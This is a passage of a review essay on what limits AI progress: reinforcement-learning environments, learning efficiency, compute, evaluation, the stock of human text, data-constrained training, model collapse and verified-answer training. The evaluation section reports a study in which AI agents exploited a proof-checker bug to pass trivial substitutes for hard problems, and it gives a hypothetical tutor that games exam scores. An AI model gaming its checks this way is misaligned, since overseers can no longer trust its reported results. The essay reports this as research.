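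This answers the objection that curiosity has no direction, but only by having people supply the direction. Jiang and colleagues also say they offer no specific method for doing the search well.

### What the demand for environments shows

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads SSI, said in a November 2025 interview (Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*) that, from what he hears, all the AI companies have teams that just produce new environments for reinforcement learning. That is hearsay, but Genewein and colleagues also report that the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pre-training (the initial training on large datasets) or more.

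This demand for environments doesn't confirm that a shortage of them is what limits AI, because a company that balances its spending would buy them even if chips or good ideas were scarcer. Environments would be a tighter limit than chips if another million dollars spent on environments improved a model more than the same amount spent on chips. The large amount of computation used in reinforcement learning doesn't settle the question either. Sutskever attributes it to long attempts at each problem that teach the model relatively little.

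He also explains companies' need for so many environments differently, as a result of poor learning. In his view, models transfer what they learn from one task to another poorly, so developers have to add practice for each skill they want. If models transferred it well, a modest number of environments would do. He suspects that developers also take inspiration from the tests on which outsiders will judge a new model, so test scores rise faster than usefulness.

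### Learning more from the same data

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first student, only more so. Developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations, which produces a model that is excellent at contests but may still handle ordinary software badly. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when told about the second, it brings back the first.

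Sutskever concludes that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. He accepts that evolution explains much of people's advantage in sight and movement. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, though he had seen little of the world beyond his parents' house. But people also become reliable at mathematics and programming, which didn't exist for most of human evolution. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, as well as useful inherited knowledge. This is plausible but inconclusive, because mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning.

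Part of the human advantage may be a good value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a simple reinforcement-learning program learns nothing until the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to save computation but not to solve the deeper problem, because a program could learn the same things more slowly without one. He has ideas about what is missing but declined to discuss them in public, so his case rests on the human example, which shows that better learning is possible but not how to build it. He also acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case some of the human advantage would come from compute.

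Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, attributes more of the problem to language. In June 2026, he said that building better language models might be one path forward but was "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he considers them a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which learn from reality to predict what will happen next and use the predictions to choose actions. LeCun argues that data from cameras, robots and other sensors needs a different approach because it is messier and harder to predict than text. If he is right, there is already much more data than current systems can use.

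Silver and Sutton also recommend world models, but they believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, while LeCun says that AI needs new paradigms. LeCun and Sutskever both have companies that are betting on new methods, which gives them a reason to stress the limits of existing ones.

Events since Sutskever's interview have weakened some of his examples. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements from 2026, including a proof from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These results suggest that poor generalisation hasn't prevented models from doing research mathematics. But Sutskever's claim is about how much experience a model needs and how far its skill carries over. A model could produce these results and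 still need far more practice than a mathematician.

On this account, if novel data became plentiful but learning methods stayed the same, models would improve mainly on tasks close to the new data. Sutskever similarly thinks that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. A better learning method would achieve more with the data developers already have. The loss formula's sensitivity to better absorption gives him some support, but the formula measures how well a model predicts more text of the same kind, while Sutskever cares most about unfamiliar situations.

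### Turning compute into data

Sutskever was once interested in self-play because it offered a way to create models "using compute only, without data". If developers can do this generally, by running simulations or searching for better answers, then they are short of data only because they are short of compute.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, who rely partly on figures from Epoch AI. Hardware improvements multiply compute per dollar by about 1.5 each year, and spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". A more recent estimate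 puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold, which would double the total to 22.5. Some of this growth may count toward the learning-efficiency account instead, since an algorithm can save compute by learning more from each token.

How long such growth would take to overcome a data shortage depends on how much generated data is worth keeping. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters only on text from a model of the same size, and keeps one token in every k. Using the earlier rates, training on a token takes 6N operations and writing one takes 2N. Each kept token therefore takes 6N + 2kN operations, and the whole run takes 1 + k/3 times as much compute as a run on existing text. The table converts this multiple into years of growth at fourfold a year.

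| Tokens kept | Cost compared with free text | Years of compute growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3 times | 0.2 |
| 1 in 12 | 5 times | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 334 times | 4.2 |

If the usable share stays constant, a data shortage only delays progress. If the share keeps falling as problems get harder, the delay could grow faster than compute can offset it. The calculation also assumes that the kept text is as useful as new human text, and that the developer can recognise it without using any resources.

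A model can use extra compute to improve its answers, and its developer can then train the next model on them, much as AlphaZero does with its moves. Genewein and colleagues point out that companies already generate vast numbers of answers for their users, some of which might be used this way. They warn, however, that giving a brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, so a program needs some idea of where to look if it is to turn compute into useful data.

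Compute might also supply the missing ideas about learning. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, tenfold annual growth in compute would be enough to run 18 times as many of them after a little over a year. Sutskever doubts that ideas need so much compute. He recalls that AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after others had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Large experiments may therefore be needed to identify good ideas, even though small ones can produce them.

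The compute account is weakest where a computer can't work out what would happen. Nobody can simulate a new organism or a complex weather system precisely over long periods. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that collect real data by controlling robotic arms in laboratories, without human help, but these agents would still have to wait for a chemical reaction that takes a week. Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to slow any AI system that has to discover new concepts from the physical world, however fast it can think of hypotheses. Self-play has limits even inside a computer. Sutskever now considers its traditional form too narrow, because competition between agents mostly trains skills such as negotiation and strategy.

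If developers could get novel data without using compute to generate and filter it, they would save that compute, which is four fifths of the total in the example with one token in 12. On the compute account, progress would therefore jump once and then depend again on how fast compute grew.

### Judging what machines produce

Recognising useful output is often harder than generating it. A model can propose a thousand drug molecules in an afternoon, but testing whether one of them cures a disease takes years. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improving AI. Nobody yet knows how to build tests that give frequent, numerical feedback on general ability and that still work once AI systems surpass people.

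Checking models' answers gets harder as models improve. Developers can compare a model's answer with a human one only on tasks that people can do, and human judges are too slow to check millions of answers. Automated judges are fast but miss some kinds of errors, and training a model heavily to satisfy a judge tends to produce answers with those errors.

Even a proof checker can fail in this way. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly copied the trick to use on other unsolved problems. The agents were exploring, copying and building on one another's discoveries, as proponents of the social theory recommend, but the checker rewarded them for cheating.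 Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers, and staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues believe these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. Other agents may therefore be useful for judging an agent's work as well as for competing with it.

Genewein and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers could automate the writing of tests, for instance by having one program set problems for another, but they don't know how to build a manageable set of tests that would measure general ability. Or they could judge AI systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success is more meaningful but rare, so the feedback is slow and noisy.

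Silver and Sutton are more hopeful, because they expect an agent's actions to be judged mostly by their consequences. But a measurement can rise without any improvement in what people want. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results, for example, might drill its pupil on past papers and teach very little of the language. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust which measurements count, so that a small amount of human judgement guides a large amount of automatic learning. That works as long as users can tell when an agent is serving them badly.

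The Evaluation Problem also complicates the idea of plentiful novel data. Data counts as novel only if learning it improves the learner, so anyone who has a large supply of novel data, already separated from the rest, has solved much of the problem of judging it. If AI systems produced more text, designs and strategies but had no better way to sort them, this account would predict little progress.

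Genewein and colleagues list evaluation as one of several possible limits, along with a shortage of data, the cost of chips and energy, the limits of neural networks, the rising difficulty of research, dependence on human concepts, and deliberate slowdown. They leave open how much each one matters. Different accounts can also be right at different times, since removing one limit may expose the next.

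### Predictions

The table, which includes the social theory for comparison, assumes that the novel data arrives free and already sorted. Few of the authors discuss this case directly, so most of the predictions are inferences from what each account treats as scarce.

| Account | Scarce input | If novel data became plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting agents | New data from agents that adapt to one another | Rapid progress, which would last only if interacting agents kept up the supply |
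| Experience without society | Data from an agent's own actions, with real feedback | Rapid progress past human ability, even for a lone agent |
| Learning efficiency | Methods that learn more from each example | Gains mainly on tasks close to the new data |
| Compute | Chips and the energy to run them | A one-off saving, then progress at the pace of compute |
| Evaluation | Reliable ways to judge output | Progress until developers could no longer tell whether models were improving |

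## Whether human text is running short and how much more can be learned from it

The arguments for interacting agents and for learning from experience both assume that learning programs have nearly used up what people have written. This is true only if little unused text remains and models have already learned most of what they can from the text they have used.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised their figures in 2024. They estimate the size of the public web from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per average page and 4 bytes per token, the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they give a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent range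 of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The range is wide mainly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models significantly worse. They also treat training on the same text several times as equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, about 100 trillion remain. Multiplying by four for repeated training gives about 400 trillion, which is also their estimate of the effective stock.

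The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, though Meta disclosed 15 trillion for Llama 3. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The full forecast also accounts for how fast computing power can grow. Its median date for a single training run to use the whole stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text.

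The forecast is hard to check because the makers of many leading models keep the size of their training sets secret. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, says that frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, 2026). The 2.4-fold trend implies about 58 trillion tokens for 2026, which fits his range, but the range is wide enough to fit much slower or faster growth too.

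The estimate covers only public text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) more tokens. Using these would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate their writers' privacy. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

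Video is harder to assess. Villalobos and colleagues equate the existing stock of video to 1,350 trillion text tokens and conclude that even together with images it is too small to prevent a shortage. But the conversion depends on how much a model can learn from each second of video, and a better learner might get far more from the same footage. The estimate also leaves out what people tell AI systems while using them and what agents find out by acting. These sources grow with use, so their eventual size is hard to predict from a count of existing text.

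Text is also much scarcer in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, according to W3Techs figures cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese also made up 1.3 per cent of the web's tokens, the public web would contain less than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. This understates how much people write in Chinese, because much of it is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with other developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing and healthcare. A Chinese model can still learn physics or programming from English text, so the shortage probably matters most for knowledge of Chinese law, institutions and everyday life.

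### Learning more from the same text

When text runs short, a developer can train the model on the same text again. Each pass over a dataset is called an epoch. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the 2023 paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating text for up to four epochs was almost as good as using new text, after which the benefit of more computation quickly faded. Under the 2023 paper's formula, each additional epoch still helps a little, but in practice too many lead to overfitting, in which the model memorises peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

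Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard training, both more epochs and larger models eventually made the loss rise. They then changed two things:

- They greatly increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving.
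- They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. One explanation for why this helps is that each model picks up on different patterns in the text.

The table shows the lowest loss for each method. For the two improved methods, this is the limit the loss would approach as the models get larger and, in the last row, also more numerous.

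| Method | Lowest loss | Text that standard training would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 458 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 1,034 million tokens |

The 5.17-fold saving in data in the last row relies on extrapolating twice, to infinitely many models and to models of infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, made up of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, achieved a 3.75-fold saving. The advantage held at up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount they tried. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained a single small model that reproduced 83 per cent of the benefit of an ensemble eight times its size.

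They also trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed, but the comparison overstates the benefit of their method because the 73-billion-token run used another team's original settings. Updating the model after smaller batches of text alone raised the 4-billion-token result from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

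Work in 2026 has made it clearer why repetition stops helping. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs, and N is again the number of parameters. The third term counts a token read ten times as ten tokens. The last term is the penalty, which is zero for a single epoch and grows with more epochs, larger models or less text. In this formula, rereading is worse than reading new text only because it causes overfitting. That can't hold for any number of epochs, since nobody could learn English from one page however often they read it. But the formula does imply that better training can replace some new text. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced P,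 the size of the penalty, by about 70 per cent.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that following such formulas could still make models worse as computation increased, because developers kept the same training settings for models of every size. On 100 million tokens, adjusting the settings for each size and adding ensembling lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 with the same computation, and to below 3.20 with ten times as much.

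Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest saving of text in ordinary pre-training, in *q0*. They saved a copy of a 1.8-billion-parameter model after every two epochs, trained each copy partly to match its predecessor's predictions, and combined the copies. With 960 epochs over 100 million tokens, they matched what the baseline in Slowrun, a contest run by their company Q Labs, would achieve with about 12.9 times as much text. Most of this saving came from older techniques, since an ordinary ensemble trained for 256 epochs already reached a factor of about 10. Returns also diminished quickly, with the new method's factor rising only from about 12 at 256 epochs to 12.9 at 960.

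Another approach changes the training task. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, while an ordinary one always predicts the next word. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models start out worse but overtake ordinary ones after enough passes over the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, say that adding noise to an ordinary model's training helps but can't make it match a diffusion model. By contrast, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable noise and weight decay. On either account, models trained in the usual way don't learn everything they could from the text.

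### Whether the savings would carry over to large models

When training models from scratch, Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion different tokens, and Mandal and colleagues only 100 million, tiny fractions of what a frontier model is trained on. Their models were also unusually large for the amount of text. Kim and colleagues' standard case had 300 million parameters for 200 million tokens and trained for 16 epochs. With the same proportions and the same number of epochs, training on 100 trillion usable tokens would take a model with 150 trillion parameters and about 1.4 × 10^30 operations. That is nearly 30 times the computation that Villalobos and colleagues expect in the training run that uses up the stock of human text, and an ensemble of five such models would need five times as much.

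Time could also be a problem. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that getting the most out of repeated text can require too many training steps in sequence to be practical. More chips don't solve this, because each step must finish before the next can start.

Even if it carried over in full, a one-time 5.17-fold saving would postpone the shortage by only about two years if training sets would otherwise keep growing 2.4-fold a year. A 12.9-fold saving would postpone it by about three. To remove the limit, learning methods would have to keep improving as fast as developers' demand for text grows.

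### Children and models

Human learning suggests that the amount of data models need could fall much further. Patel estimates that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has read 100,000 times as many. Patel also notes that a student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

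The experiments with fixed data allow a closer comparison, because their datasets are about as large as a person's. By Patel's count, a child has taken in 100 million tokens by about age nine. Mandal and colleagues' best models, trained on 960 passes through that much web text, correctly answered 49 per cent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a test of easy school science on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. Web pages differ from what children hear, and many nine-year-olds would struggle with some of the questions. But children also learn to hold a conversation and follow unfamiliar instructions, usually without hearing the same thing hundreds of times.

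Critics object that evolution shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, which could count as training. However, the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, which is far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's trillions of connections. It could still encode useful instincts and a good method of learning. If the method matters most, the comparison does show that machines could learn from much less data, but if the instincts do, machines may first need to acquire the equivalent from data.

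Children also see, touch and move things, and they get answers when they speak. A word count includes none of this. People born blind still learn to speak fluently, so sight isn't essential, but they have other senses and people who respond to them. Models learn far more than any one person does, including dozens of languages and the basics of most professions. A ratio of 100,000 to 1 therefore exaggerates the difference in efficiency. A fairer test would compare how much data a person and a model need to learn the same new skill, starting from similar knowledge.

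### Whether past progress came from data or algorithms

If models improved in the past mainly because they got better data, a shortage would be more serious than if they improved because of better algorithms. Jack Morris argues for data in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He names four breakthroughs and says that each allowed developers to use a new source of data on a large scale:

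- AlexNet and its successors used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.
- Transformers used the text of the web.
- Training on human feedback used people's judgements of which answers were better.
- Reasoning models used verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer automatically.

Morris thinks most of the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that another design might have done the transformer's job. In his main example, researchers spent about a year developing a different kind of network, which eventually performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that there is an upper limit to what any method can learn from a dataset.

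There must be some limit to how much can be learned from a given body of text, but two designs performing equally well doesn't show that either has reached it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the lowest loss fell from 3.75 to 3.17 on the same text. Morris's history is also compatible with algorithms having been essential, since the web existed long before 2017 and somebody had to find a method that could use it.

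Studies that try to measure the two contributions seem to reach opposite results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time to see how much each had helped, and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computation. When the researchers extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, switching to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Training smaller models on more text accounted for 3.7, and other improvements for 2.6. Multiplied together, these explain a factor of about 3,360, which leaves 6.5 for better data and everything else.

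By contrast, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) attribute most of the gain to data. They compared models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

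Much of the disagreement comes from what each study could detect. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison begins after the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Patel and Han also consider it naive to conclude from their result that work on models mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments that varied the dataset. They instead took an estimate from other research, a gain of at most threefold, which they considered highly uncertain. They also count the move to training on more text per parameter as an algorithmic improvement, although it works by using more data. Together, the studies suggest that the transformer brought the largest single gain and that, since then, better data has probably contributed more than better models.

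Other, weaker evidence points the same way. Patel argues that open models stay within about four months of the best closed ones because developers can copy data from a rival's model by asking it questions, but can't copy its training tricks. But training tricks also spread through published research and employees who change jobs. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, but sees signs that real algorithmic improvements have begun to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says most progress in software may have come from data quality, and warns that changing some assumptions could alter the estimates almost tenfold.

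If a shortage of text were already limiting pre-training, its results should have begun to level off. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the figures as evidence that pre-training still works. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, though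 he doubts this himself.

The recent fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training has reached its limit, at least for code. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI found more data or learned more from the data it had. Larger models, better methods and better training code would all lower the curve.

### How to tell which limit is tighter

A direct test would give two teams the same model, text and budget. One team would spend the money on buying or producing new text, and the other on learning more from the existing text through extra epochs, ensembles or research into better methods. If the second team's model performed better on tasks that neither model had trained for, absorption would be the tighter limit. The test would have to use trillions of tokens, because the data savings found with millions may not hold at that scale.

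*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) presents a formula for choosing between new text and more epochs, or passes over the same text. The formula gives the usual balance between model size and data when text is free, and smaller datasets with more epochs as text gets more expensive. Rereading could therefore become common because good text costs more, even if nobody finds a better way to learn.

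Repeating the experiment of Kim and colleagues with more text would also help show how much is left to learn. If very different training methods all reached about the same loss, there would probably be little left to learn from that text, as Morris suspects. At 200 million tokens their losses differ widely, so standard training does not learn all it could from small datasets. It is still unknown whether the same is true of the datasets used for frontier models. Better absorption also can't supply information that the text doesn't contain. The libraries of 1800, for example, did not contain the result of Young's experiment.

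## Whether a model can learn something new from its own output

A model that has learned all it can from human text could still write more text and train on that. If this worked indefinitely, a single model could supply its own novel data without more human writing or other agents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have improved language models this way with sophisticated methods, but warn that naive training on a model's own output tends to remove rare cases, which leaves later models less to learn from.

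### Whether processing can add information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule the idea out. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a model has learned from, and Y anything that the model produces from X without consulting the world again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

The mutual information between X and W, written I(X; W), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in another room, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports the result. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes 0.53 of it. A model could summarise the report, translate it or write a thousand commentaries on it, but someone who read them all would know no more about the coin than someone who read only the report.

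In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that such theorems miss much of what learners gain from data, because the theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so telling such an observer the factors adds no information, but telling a person with a pencil would save several minutes' work. A proof likewise follows from its axioms, but a student who learns it can then solve problems they couldn't solve before. AlphaZero started from little more than the rules of the game, yet its network ended up storing megabytes of knowledge about how to play.

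Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset X. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the program P with the lowest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. The length of the winning program is the data's "epiplexity". It is small for a repeating pattern, which a short program predicts perfectly. It is also small for random digits, because a longer program would predict them no better than a short one. It is large only if the data contain a lot of structure that the learner has time to find.

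To test whether simple computation can create such structure, they used rows of 64 black or white cells. A rule recolours each cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

- Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the last row as well as possible and had nothing more to learn.
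- Under rule 30, they made no progress.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving as they used more compute.

Computation alone can therefore produce data worth learning from, but a very similar computation can produce trivia or noise. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can find, not whether that structure is useful, so a model that has mastered rule 54 won't necessarily be better at anything else.

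The data-processing inequality still applies to facts about the world. A model trained on the libraries of 1800 could have taught itself a great deal of mathematics, but not the result of Young's interference experiment.

### Model collapse

The simplest way to use a model's output is to train a successor on it without filtering it, and repeat. This usually leads to model collapse, in which rare cases and variety disappear over the generations.

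A bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose you draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that, and so on. Each fit measures the spread of the samples around their own mean, which is slightly closer to them than the true mean is, so the fitted variance is on average 99 per cent of the previous one. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of the original. A curve that narrow, with the same centre, produces values more than two of the original standard deviations from the centre about once in 1,000 draws, compared with once in 22 at the start.

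Most runs lose more variance than the average, and about half end with less than 13 per cent of the original variance. This happens because the random errors multiply, so a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves a loss of 1 per cent. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance would correct the average, but half of the runs would still end with less than about 36 per cent of the original variance.

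Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 samples per generation, the average variance would still be 99 per cent of the original after 100 generations. Language models can generate far more text than that, but any one rare fact appears in very little of it. If a disease appears on one in a million of the pages a model generates, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will appear on none of a million generated pages, and the next model trained on those pages can't learn about it from them.

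According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* paper that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the real data. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, a language model always produces the same token. Small samples are one cause, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other kinds of error that build up over the generations. One arises when a model can't represent the real data exactly, and the other when training doesn't find the best version of the model.

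In practice, developers can keep their original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models of various sizes and designs tend towards collapse if each generation's output replaces the real data, but not if developers keep the real data and add each new batch to it. In a simplified mathematical setting, keeping the real data and adding to it also holds the error below a fixed limit, however many generations pass. The bell curve behaves similarly if one keeps every earlier sample and adds 100 new ones each time. Generation t then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²), which approaches 1 so quickly that the average variance never falls below 98 per cent of the original.

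Researchers disagree about whether keeping earlier data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real data is mixed with synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, since a model's error can stay below a limit and still be higher than with real data alone.

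A model can avoid collapse without learning anything new. The bell curve fitted to all the accumulated samples ends up almost where it began, and it contains no information about the original distribution that the first 100 samples lacked. To get further, the developer has to select the output that is correct, even when it is unusual, and the wrong filter makes matters worse. If the developer discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of the samples in each generation, the variance would fall by about a quarter each time, to about 6 per cent of the original after ten generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimation accelerates collapse.

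### Training on verified answers

A verifier can do this for problems with checkable answers. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works as follows, with the numbers that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used in their experiments:

1. The developer gives the model 128 problems.
2. The model writes eight answers to each, with some randomness so that they differ.
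3. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is a program, and scores it 1 or 0.
4. Training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.
5. The updated model tries the next 128 problems.

A simpler version keeps only the correct answers and trains on them as if they were ordinary text.

GRPO, a popular algorithm for the fourth step, measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is above or below its group's average. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight times in 92 per cent of groups, so it rarely learns from its hardest problems.

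A verifier that checks a model's answers adds information that the model lacked. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, identifying it provides about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). If the verifier uses an answer key, this information comes from the people who solved the problems. A proof checker produces it by computation alone, so AlphaProof could learn from millions of proofs that no human had written.

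### Whether verified training creates new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

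where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts contributes only 0.01 to pass@1 but 0.92 to pass@256. If training merely makes such successes more frequent, pass@1 will rise a lot and pass@256 hardly at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows their results from training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and testing it on those problems and 821 others.

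| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a contest with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 at least once in many attempts. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Luck doesn't explain the original model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found valid reasoning for 24.

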